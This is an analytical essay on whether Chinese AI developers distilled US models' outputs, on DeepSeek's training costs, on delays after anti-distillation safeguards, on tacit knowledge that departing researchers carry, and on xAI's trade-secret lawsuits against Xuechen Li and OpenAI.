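Suppose a DeepSeek model calls itself ChatGPT. The chance of that might be 80% if DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs, and 50% if it only collected web pages full of ChatGPT's replies. (Both numbers are invented.) The ratio is 1.6, so someone who started at even odds should now put the probability that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs at about 62%. If a classifier then finds that the model also writes like ChatGPT, multiplying the odds by 1.6 again, to reach 72%, would count the same evidence twice. The name and the style both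 come from having ChatGPT's text in the training data.

The other evidence can be set out in the same way:

| Evidence | If DeepSeek's account is true | If DeepSeek deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that resemble ChatGPT's | Fairly likely, through the web | Likely, unless DeepSeek filtered them |
| People apparently linked to DeepSeek took large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024 | Possible, for testing or for writing software | Expected |
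| R1-Zero's score in mathematics | Expected | Possible, if the outputs went into other skills |
| Other laboratories reproduced the method | Expected | Equally expected, since the method works either way |
| DeepSeek keeps its training data private | Likely, as most developers do | Likely |

The traffic makes it seem likely that people at DeepSeek collected OpenAI's outputs for some purpose, but R1-Zero makes it unlikely that R1's mathematical ability depended on them. The other evidence on either side is weak. DeepSeek's heavy use of Claude in the summer of 2026 adds little, because the company could have started distilling, or greatly increased it, after releasing R1 a year and a half earlier.

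OpenAI might get better evidence if it still has the replies it sent to the suspicious accounts in 2024. It could check whether R1 assigns those replies a higher probability than new replies to similar requests, as Anthropic could do with Kimi. R1's weights are public, so DeepSeek couldn't prevent the test.

### The $5.6 million training cost

DeepSeek's reputation for low-cost training rests on a figure of about $5.6 million in its report on V3. DeepSeek calculated this by pricing about 2.8 million hours of processor time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1 cost another $294,000, according to the *Nature* paper's supplement. Scientific American compares the total with the tens of millions of dollars that rival models probably cost.

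The three agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation", but they don't estimate that cost. Kratsios, at the White House, had made a similar point in April 2026, arguing that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match US ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

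"True cost" could mean the money DeepSeek paid for the data, which was probably small. Suppose it had bought 800,000 examples from a US model, about as many as it later used to distil R1 into smaller models. At 10,000 tokens each and $60 per million tokens, they would have cost $480,000. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), resellers charge Chinese customers 70 to 90% less than the official price, which would reduce the bill to between $48,000 and $144,000. That would add about 1 to 3% to the $5.6 million.

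The agencies may instead mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data by itself. That could be far more, since a teacher model is the product of years of research. But this is a saving, not a cost, so it belongs in an estimate of how much DeepSeek gained. Nobody can calculate it without knowing which data DeepSeek used and what it would have done without that data.

Distillation is also a poor explanation for this number. About 96% of the processor time went into pretraining, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The agencies say the six accused companies together extracted "billions of tokens". Even 100 billion would be less than 1% of V3's pretraining data, so pretraining would have cost practically the same without them. DeepSeek attributes the low cost of this stage to efficient engineering, including a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each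 token.

The $5.6 million figure is misleading because it covers only the computing for one successful run. It omits salaries, failed experiments and earlier research, as DeepSeek wrote in the V3 report. Many people who repeated the figure treated it as the price of building a company like DeepSeek. If distillation saved DeepSeek money, it probably did so in the experiments and data preparation that the figure leaves out.

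### Distillation in Chinese documents

The accusations against DeepSeek depend mainly on records that US companies hold. For the wider industry, Reuters examined what Chinese organisations had written about their own work. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and spoke to people in the industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found Chinese military researchers training domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

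Some of the documents explicitly describe using the output of OpenAI's models to train other models. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such teams.

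The access records don't show whether a company trained on the outputs it collected, but in papers like these Alibaba's researchers wrote that they had.

The review is much less informative about how common or important distillation is. Three hundred documents can show that the practice exists in universities, software companies and factories, but not what share of Chinese developers rely on it. The examples also concern smaller models or research projects, not the flagship models that compete with Claude and GPT. A company that had trained its best model on Claude against Anthropic's rules would have a strong reason not to publish a paper about it, so the documents may understate the use of distillation in flagship models.

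A similar search of American papers would also find plenty of distillation. The s1 researchers, some of whom were at Stanford, disclosed in their paper that they trained on Gemini's traces. Lambert recalls that American academics used to worry openly about whether they could train on commercial models' outputs, and that the worry faded in 2024 because no provider had taken action against small developers. Without a matching review of American papers, the Reuters findings don't show that Chinese developers distil more than others do.

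The documents offer some evidence of why developers use distillation. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it lets developers reuse the result of one expensive query, which appeals to those short of computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but don't tell companies to use American models as teachers.

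### One factor or the main one

US officials have claimed more than any of this evidence shows. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

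Lambert takes a similar view and, unlike either side, gives some arithmetic. If each exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as he assumes, the roughly 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 would total between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3, an open American model he helped train, contained 20 billion. He thinks it would be reasonable to use ten times as many, so the two companies may have collected enough to improve their models noticeably. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges hardly enough for a serious experiment.

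The result depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange. The agencies refer to billions of tokens and millions of exchanges. If the two figures are similar multiples, such as 5 billion tokens and 5 million exchanges, the average exchange was closer to 1,000 tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax would then have collected about 16 billion tokens, somewhat less than Olmo 3's examples contained. A provider could remove this uncertainty by publishing the number of tokens as well as the number of exchanges.

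Lambert also dismisses the DeepSeek figure a little too quickly. On his own assumption, 150,000 exchanges contain roughly 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, up to about a fifth of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. The s1 experiment nearly doubled a mathematics score with just 1,000 traces. A negligible effect is plausible for DeepSeek because it already had a strong reasoning model of its own, which left much less ability for a small set of examples to bring out.

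Lambert's better argument is that reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing in that stage. A company that bought every reply Claude ever wrote would still need the processors, tasks and engineers for this stage. He cites published Chinese research as evidence that the leading companies there are very good at reinforcement learning, and concludes that distillation isn't a crucial factor in what they achieve after pretraining.

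But Lambert wrote in February 2026, before Anthropic reported far larger volumes. The larger volumes mostly undermine the argument based on small quantities, but not the one based on reinforcement learning.

Wildeford and Bearman call for sanctions against the distillers, but accept that the size of the benefit is "unclear and disputed" and that Chinese companies make real advances of their own. They worry that distillation makes those companies look more independent than they are. Lambert says that Chinese laboratories pay more attention to benchmarks and therefore look a bit closer to the American ones than they are. If so, some of the narrowing of the gap that officials attribute to distillation did not happen.

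Which factor was the "main reason" also depends on how contributions are measured. If distillation and better engineering each make the other more useful, removing either one would widen the gap by more than adding it alone would have narrowed it. An official and an engineer could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about which was the main reason.

### The delays of late 2026

Anthropic tightened its defences in September and October 2026, which should have slowed any company that depended on Claude's reasoning. On 26 November, Reuters reported that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI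 model development* (2026).

The effect is harder to measure because the supply of computing power changed in the same weeks. On 19 November, a US rule took effect that requires licences before overseas data centres can supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Z.AI had still hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the same person said the rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

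Moonshot hadn't missed a release date. It expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. That forecast is about chips, so it isn't evidence for or against distillation.

The safeguards probably did delay Z.AI somewhat, because a rule that took effect on 19 November can't easily explain why a model due that month was still unfinished, unless data centres had begun turning Chinese customers away earlier. But the person said "partly", and GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model Z.AI had been building on. Training runs of that size often go wrong for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's safeguards. Z.AI was evidently still able to make progress, since it released another model, GLM-5.4, that same week and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

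Even a delay caused entirely by the safeguards would be hard to interpret. Z.AI had used Claude to clean reasoning traces, grade answers and filter data. A company that loses a tool in the middle of a project has to rebuild part of its process. The delay would show how long that took, but not how good the company's models would be a year later, after it had found another tool.

Uren predicted in July that US government action would have little effect, because Chinese users get access to American models through a profitable grey market that has many customers besides AI companies. If the account of Z.AI's delay is right, technical changes by the providers had more effect than Uren expected government action to have. But it may be too early to tell, since the resellers have had only a couple of months to adapt.

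Distillation and computing power are hard to separate for a deeper reason, which is that each can partly replace the other. Lambert describes buying another model's outputs as a shortcut to more computing, and a much easier one than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. A company that loses one can lean on the other, while a company that loses both can't. Here are some invented delays, in months, for a company's next model:

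| | Keeps overseas computing | Loses overseas computing |
|---|---|---|
| Can still extract reasoning traces | 0 | 4 |
| Can no longer extract them | 2 | 9 |

An observer who sees only the change from 0 to 9 months can't fill in the other two cells. The loss of reasoning traces accounts for 2 of those months if it comes first and 5 if it comes last.

To fill in these cells, researchers would need companies that lost either the ability to distill or access to processors, but kept the other. The new safeguards apply to distillers everywhere, while the chip rule applies only to Chinese companies, so a developer in Europe or India that had been distilling Claude would belong in the lower left cell. A Chinese company that had never distilled much but rented its processors abroad would show the effect of the chip rule. For each company, researchers would want the planned and actual release dates,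 the processor hours available each week, and the number of reasoning tokens it extracted before and after the change. Providers have some of the token counts and data centres have some of the records of processor hours, but the release plans are mostly internal.

Test scores for separate skills might be easier to get. A chip shortage should slow a company's progress in nearly everything that needs heavy training. Losing Claude's traces should most harm the skills for which they were most useful, such as long tasks on a computer, and do much less harm to mathematics, which models can learn from many other sources. If the Chinese models of early 2027 keep up in mathematics but fall behind in computer use, that will suggest that distillation mattered, at least for computer use. If they fall behind equally in both, the chip shortage is the more likely cause.

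## What departing researchers carry with them

A company that can no longer extract Claude's reasoning can still hire people who know how to train a good model. Cursor's engineers took what they had learned from Composer 2 to SpaceX, and Wang Yunhe left Huawei to start a company. Some of what such people know could be written down in a short memo, but the rest is harder to describe. The best evidence that this second kind of knowledge matters comes from work on lasers and nuclear weapons.

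### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell", and called this tacit knowledge. For example, most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who studied technology at Edinburgh, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. This definition includes tricks that nobody has bothered to write down, which stop being tacit once someone does, and knowledge that may be impossible to write down, such as a sense of when an experiment looks wrong.

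In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) followed this kind of knowledge from one physics laboratory to another. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, in 1970. It made a good test case because it was clear whether a finished laser worked. Anyone who had already built one could make the simplest version in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, interviewed their staff, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped spread the technique to Britain.

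Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Four of the 12 main transfers involved someone moving for a longer period. In two failed attempts, the adviser had all the details but had never built a laser.

In a later interview, Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins said that someone who had seen another laboratory's laser would know to build a frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the electrode too long for the laser to work.

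The experts were sometimes wrong about their own laser. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A second laboratory could not achieve this. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

The study doesn't fully separate knowledge that scientists couldn't put into words from information they chose to withhold. One scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth", and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that published articles never contain enough for anyone to repeat the work. A team that failed when working only from a paper may therefore have lacked withheld information rather than skill. Collins also chose a new, experimental field because it suited the argument, and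 acknowledged that it was not typical of science.

### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi make a similar argument about nuclear weapons in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), first published in 1995. They interviewed US weapons designers and compared the histories of national programs.

By 1943 physicists understood the principle of an atomic bomb well, and the first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for about 18 scientists and their assistants. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, mostly because of practical problems nobody had foreseen. In the 1980s designers had programs of up to a million lines to predict an explosion, but they still considered a prediction within 25% of the measured energy pretty good. New designers needed about five years to become useful. One experienced designer tried to put the necessary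 judgment into a classified textbook and found that it couldn't be done.

If documents were enough, countries that obtained another program's designs should have built a bomb much faster than the Americans did. The approximate times were:

| Program | Years to first test | What it had from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 4 | A detailed diagram and description |
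| Britain | 5 | Los Alamos veterans and a manual written from memory |
| France | 5 | Some veterans of producing the nuclear material, none known from weapons design |
| China | 9 | General Soviet training and some shredded papers |

The Soviet team had to repeat the Americans' calculations and experiments even though it was copying their bomb. But in the table, Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union despite having veterans of the American project. That is some evidence against the idea that people are the best carriers of know-how, though the most likely reason for the difference is that Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority, while Britain's struggled to get skilled staff.

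All five countries also had to produce the nuclear material, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Many of the designers had a reason to stress experience, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. But MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the minority in the weapons laboratories who favoured a ban didn't deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

### What this looks like in an AI laboratory

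Code, training data and internal reports are explicit knowledge, as distinct from a researcher's know-how. A departing researcher can copy them in minutes, and they work equally well for anyone who has them.

Researchers also remember which experiments failed. This negative knowledge is easy to put into words and can save a great deal of computing. Suppose a laboratory has 20 ideas for improving its training, exactly one of them works, and it tests them one at a time in random order. Finding the right one takes (20 + 1)/2, or 10.5, tests on average. If a new colleague doesn't know which idea works but remembers that 15 of them failed elsewhere, five ideas remain and the average falls to three tests, a saving of 7.5.

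Remembered failures can also mislead. A researcher who remembered that fast division ruined one of Cursor's training runs, but forgot that this happened with only one number format, would give the same kind of advice as the laboratory that insisted on precise electrodes.

Tacit knowledge covers what such rules don't, such as how to keep a large training run stable. Google's researchers reported in 2022 that the error of PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions during training. Each time, they went back to a copy saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when they fed them to the model at another point in training, so the data alone didn't explain the jumps. Meta published its engineers' logbook for OPT-175B the same year, and reported that hardware failures had led to at least 35 manual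 restarts in about two months.

Anyone can now read about these remedies, but an engineer still has to judge whether a small jump will pass by itself or waste a week of computing. Someone who has watched many runs is probably better at this. Choosing what to try next takes similar judgment, and so does deciding how to mix code, mathematics and web pages in the training data, because results from small models don't always hold for large ones.

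Yi Tay, who left Google and helped found the startup Reka, gave an unusually direct account of this in 2024. Reka couldn't afford to compare settings as systematically as a large company would. Tay wrote that the team relied on intuition built up over their careers and got the settings right in relatively few attempts. They couldn't bring Google's software, and Tay found the software available outside Google much worse. As a founder, Tay had an interest in praising the team's intuition, and there was no comparison with a team that had the same computers but lacked that intuition. But the account matches what the laser builders told Collins.

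### Separating knowledge from talent

When a company improves after hiring a star researcher, the cause may be the researcher's knowledge or just their ability. The company may also have hired the researcher because it was already expanding in that field, and would have improved anyway. Economists have tried to separate these explanations using patents, which cite the earlier inventions they build on.

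In 1999, Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut studied citations to important semiconductor patents. They found that companies in some regions, above all Silicon Valley, drew on local inventions more than the industry's concentration there would explain, and that engineers' moves between companies influenced this local flow of knowledge. But neighbouring companies also share suppliers and investors, and their engineers meet socially, so it is hard to tell how much the moves contributed.

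Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal improved on this in 2011 by following the same patents before and after their inventor changed jobs. They compared each one with a similar patent whose inventor the company hadn't hired:

effect = (recruit's patent, after − before) − (similar patent, after − before).

Suppose a company's yearly citations to a recruit's old patents rise from one to four, while its citations to the similar patents rise from one to two. Subtracting the second increase from the first removes the effect of the company's growing interest in the field, which leaves two citations a year as the effect of the hire. Singh and Agrawal found that hiring an inventor increased a company's use of that inventor's earlier work by about 219%. Recruits citing their own earlier work accounted for almost half of the increase, and their share stayed high for years.

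This is good evidence that people bring ideas with them, but talent could still explain part of the increase. A gifted recruit produces more inventions, and so has more chances to cite old ones. This objection applies less to the colleagues' citations. Patents are also public, so the company could have read them without hiring anyone. The increase shows that people help a company notice and use written knowledge, which is not quite the same as bringing unwritten knowledge.

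People who change jobs also differ from those who stay, and researchers can use changes in the law to get around this problem. A non-compete clause bars employees from joining a competitor for a time after they leave. Michigan refused to enforce these clauses until 1985, when its legislature changed the law, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that after the change, Michigan's inventors switched employers less often, compared with inventors in states that still didn't enforce the clauses. The drop was larger for specialists and for people whose skills were tied to one company. Since the law didn't select people by ability, talent can't easily explain the difference. But the study measured whether people moved, not what they brought with them. To measure that, researchers would have to find out whether the companies that missed out on these hires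 made slower progress.

### The people who built DeepSeek's models

The best-known study of an AI company's staff, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), suggests that most of DeepSeek's researchers had never worked in the United States. Zegart and Johnston looked up everyone credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Of the 201 people with recorded affiliations, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at a US institution, 31 of them for just one year. When they added two newer papers in a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, the share who had only been at Chinese institutions fell slightly, to 53.5%.

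The list of US affiliations includes Google and Intel but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. If the list is roughly right, few of DeepSeek's researchers could have brought know-how directly from the US companies that led the field. The core team was more international, though, as only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers on record.

Some of the individual records behind the totals are unreliable. The study lists Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and made his career as an investor in China. The record for another supposed DeepSeek author, Minghua Zhang, matches a climate scientist at Stony Brook University. The listed institutions also include a children's hospital and several drug companies. OpenAlex has probably merged people who share a name.

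Merging usually makes a career look longer, more international and more often cited, so it could explain some of the study's most striking cases, the nine researchers who spent at least five years in the United States and averaged 4,541 citations. If so, the true share of purely homegrown staff would be higher than 55%, though other errors would lower it. OpenAlex records only the affiliations that people give on publications, so it misses a degree or job that produced no papers. A Chinese address can also belong to a US company such as Microsoft, which has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998.

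Not everyone in the study trained models. DeepSeek's V3 report listed 197 authors, of whom 30 worked only on labelling data and 17 worked in business and compliance. Zegart and Johnston describe researchers who returned from the United States as a one-way transfer of knowledge to China. That may be true of general research skills, but someone would learn little about running the largest training jobs from a year at a US university, because those jobs mostly take place inside companies.

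### Moves between laboratories and across borders

In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. These figures show where people wanted to work, but they are a poor measure of how much know-how Anthropic gained. A fast-growing company hires from all its rivals, and one person who has run a very large training job may know more of value than 20 others.

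Former OpenAI staff, some of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021 and had trained a first version of Claude by 2022. Their experience very probably helped, but they also had talent and plenty of money, and OpenAI had already published a long paper on GPT-3. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and released V3 about a year and a half later, with no recorded OpenAI veterans. However, it grew out of an investment firm that already had computers and AI staff, and other developers had published far more by then.

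Employers clearly think that what departing staff know stays valuable for a while. California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, but British courts can, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff in Britain to stay out of the industry for up to a year. The payments suggest that Google expected their knowledge to lose much of its value in that time, or that it wanted to discourage them from leaving at all.

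Chinese rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). In April, China had blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI startup in Singapore with Chinese roots.

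Some top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, already needed permission to travel. Bloomberg reported in late September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need it too, even for short trips, according to the Taiwanese news report *怕都跑去美國？* (Newtalk, 2026). This isn't a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether the rule covers every restricted employee's family. According to a later Newtalk report, the stated aim is to stop technical knowledge from leaking abroad. But a government that only wanted to keep its most talented engineers would do the same, so the restrictions are weak evidence of which aim matters more.

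They may also push some people out. Bloomberg suggested that specialists with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, according to the Ukrainian news report *Побоюються витоку технологій* (InternetUA, 2026). Similarly, Marx, Fleming and Singh found in 2015 that inventors left Michigan for states that didn't enforce non-compete clauses, and that the effect was stronger among those whose work had more influence.

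### Whether people still carry much that is unique

Some of what a departing researcher knows is already in print. The PaLM and OPT reports, like those from DeepSeek and Cursor, describe remedies that engineers once learned only on the job. A little more openness might help considerably. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a set of Russian measurements that other scientists took about 20 years to repeat. Collins stresses personal contact, but also suggests that a small addition to written reports would help others reproduce results.

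AI systems may change what departing researchers take with them more than publication does, because they now do a growing share of the research. A system that runs experiments can record everything it tried, so anyone with access can look up failures that previously only the researchers would have remembered. A departing engineer then takes less knowledge that the company doesn't still have, but a copied folder of those records is worth more. A laboratory that uses another company's model for this work also sends that company some of its know-how, as SenseTime did if it really had Claude start and monitor its training runs.

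The weapons designers' experience is a reason to doubt that human judgment will quickly become worthless. They still relied on judgment when they had excellent computers, partly because full tests were rare and expensive. AI researchers can run thousands of small experiments, so a newcomer can learn to train small models fairly fast. The largest training runs are more like nuclear tests in that few people have seen many of them, and experience with them should stay scarce for longer.

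But an AI system could learn this judgment from the records of past runs. MacKenzie notes that the boundary between explicit and tacit knowledge moves as machines take over skills. In the nuclear case, skills that nobody could write down were also hard to copy. If a model learned such a skill, anyone with the file containing its weights could copy it perfectly, even if nobody could explain it.

### Why know-how leaves no fingerprint

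The exact tests for reused weights and planted marks work because they rely on random numbers that two companies would almost never share by chance. Know-how has no such random part, and competent laboratories tend to arrive at similar recipes because a good data mixture or a stable training method helps everyone. An examiner also cannot shuffle a recipe, as Zhu and colleagues shuffled hidden units, to find out how often unrelated laboratories would match.

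Suppose a laboratory hires a rival's engineer and within a year adopts the rival's data mixture. If the laboratory was certain to adopt the mixture once the engineer shared it, and a third of similar laboratories would have found it on their own in that year, the match triples the odds that the engineer shared it, which still leaves plenty of room for doubt. Outsiders usually couldn't make this comparison, because most laboratories keep their data mixtures private.

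An arbitrary detail that appears in both companies' code, such as an odd constant that does nothing useful, would be better evidence. But people tend to remember that a method worked rather than the exact value of a setting, so a match in such details usually means that somebody copied a file. Lawsuits over departing staff tend to focus on files.

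## Trade secret cases over departing AI staff

A US company that thinks a former employee took valuable knowledge to a competitor can sue under trade secret law. Nearly every state has its own trade secret law, and Congress added a federal one, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, in 2016. The law covers unwritten knowledge as well as documents, but companies have found it much easier to show that someone took files than that a competitor used them.

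### What the owner has to prove

The information must be valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by lawful means. A training method that DeepSeek or Cursor has published is no longer anyone's secret. In 2026 a federal appeals court overturned a $40 million verdict because the jury instructions had wrongly required the accused company to prove that the claimed secrets could have been discovered lawfully, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. Presumably the owner must instead prove that the secrets couldn't have been discovered that way.

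The owner must also have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of posts by the US law firm Beck Reed Riden, lists the steps xAI described in one complaint. They included confidentiality agreements, limits on who could open the code for its Grok models, and monitoring of unusual downloads.

Finally, the owner must show misappropriation. Judge Rita Lin listed its three forms in *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026): acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means; disclosing it without the owner's consent; and using it without the owner's consent. Improper means include theft, bribery, and persuading someone to break a duty of confidentiality. Independent discovery is lawful, so if two laboratories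 separately find the same data mixture, both can keep it secret and neither can sue the other.

Trade secret law doesn't give an employer a claim to a worker's general skill, knowledge and experience, even if the employer paid for the training. An engineer who learned at Google to judge whether an unstable training run will recover can use that judgment anywhere. But the exact settings of Google's runs may be a trade secret, even if the engineer only remembers them and has no written copy. In 1999 Washington State's highest court held that client information an insurance salesman had memorised deserved the same protection as a written list.

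The line is hardest to draw for failed experiments. The drafters of the model law that most states have adopted wrote that it can protect the results of long, expensive research showing that a process doesn't work. If Cursor hadn't disclosed that fast division ruined a training run, it might have claimed that finding as a secret. But an engineer who knows about the failure can hardly be expected to repeat it at a new company, and the old employer would struggle to prove why a competitor didn't run an experiment.

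When deciding whether information is a trade secret, judges consider how specific it is and how widely people in the field know it. They are more likely to decide that it is one when the employee took documents.

### Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI, now part of SpaceX, in 2024 and became a senior engineer responsible for reinforcement learning on Grok 4. xAI alleges in its lawsuit that Li took its secrets in July 2025, after selling $7 million in xAI stock and accepting a job at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that xAI accuses Li of stealing the "entire code base". Li denies wrongdoing.

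On 2 September 2025 Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). It required Li to hand over devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's material. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, Li could not have any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, or discuss the subject with a competitor's staff, suppliers or customers. OpenAI had offered Li a job on 28 July but withdrew the offer.

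By then Li was also under criminal investigation. According to Li's court filings, as described by Beck Reed Riden, FBI agents had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. Li's lawyers objected that answering xAI's questions could help prosecutors. Lin ruled that Li had to attend questioning but could refuse to answer individual questions under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Li is the person best placed to say where the files went, but has good reason to stay silent whether or not the accusation is true.

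Both the lawsuit against Li and the FBI investigation were still under way in June 2026, according to Heise's *AI secrets*.

### Eight departures to one competitor

xAI sued OpenAI separately on 24 September 2025. It named eight people who had left xAI that summer, nearly all for OpenAI, and argued that OpenAI had recruited them to get its secrets. In the January 2026 notice, Lin went through the allegations about each person and explained why they seemed insufficient:

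| Former xAI employee | What xAI alleged | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Copied source code while OpenAI was recruiting | Never worked at OpenAI |
| Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer | Copied source code and took a video of Elon Musk discussing company plans, about a month before starting at OpenAI | No facts suggested any use of them at OpenAI |
| A finance executive | Reacted with hostility when xAI asked for a signed certification on departure | People have many reasons to be hostile to a former employer |
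| Two employees | Shared xAI information with an unnamed third party | It may not have been a trade secret, and nothing suggested they did it for OpenAI |
| One employee | Tried to open xAI's information | The attempt failed |
| Two employees | Left for OpenAI | xAI alleged no specific act by either |

Judge Lin dismissed the case on 24 February but let xAI revise its complaint. Lin accepted that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). But xAI had sued only OpenAI, and it had offered no facts suggesting that OpenAI encouraged the copying or that anyone there used the files.

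xAI's best evidence of encouragement was the timing. Li and Fraiture had both used an encrypted messaging app to talk to the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they copied files. The recruiter had also sent Li a cheerful "nw!" at about the time of one download, but xAI didn't know what Li had said to prompt it. Timing like this is weak evidence, because people who are about to change jobs talk to recruiters, and people who are about to change jobs are also the ones most likely to copy files. The two would often coincide even if the recruiter knew nothing about the copying.

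xAI's lawyers objected that they couldn't get proof of encouragement until discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) reports that Lin rejected this argument. In March the judge also refused a six-month pause, saying that xAI should have investigated before it sued (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)).

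xAI's difficulty was real, since a company that secretly encouraged a theft would keep the evidence to itself. The opposite rule has a cost too. Any company that lost staff to a competitor could then demand to search the competitor's internal records, and the two are often working on the same things.

### The interview presentation

xAI's revised complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave during OpenAI's recruitment process. The slides allegedly described xAI's training recipes, which had worked best, and problems xAI had run into, all of which would be valuable to a competitor.

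Lin dismissed this version too, on 15 June 2026, in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California). The judge held that asking candidates about past work is routine in hiring and doesn't by itself encourage them to reveal secrets. xAI hadn't alleged that OpenAI asked for anything proprietary, and a good engineer can describe the technical side of a project without revealing its secrets.

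xAI also argued that OpenAI's engineers must have recognised the secrets when they heard them, partly because the first slide said "confidential". Lin replied that this depended on three assumptions:

1. Li showed that slide or read the label aloud.
2. The engineers took the label to refer to xAI's material, and not to Li's own agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment private.
3. They realised that the material was a trade secret and not just sensitive.

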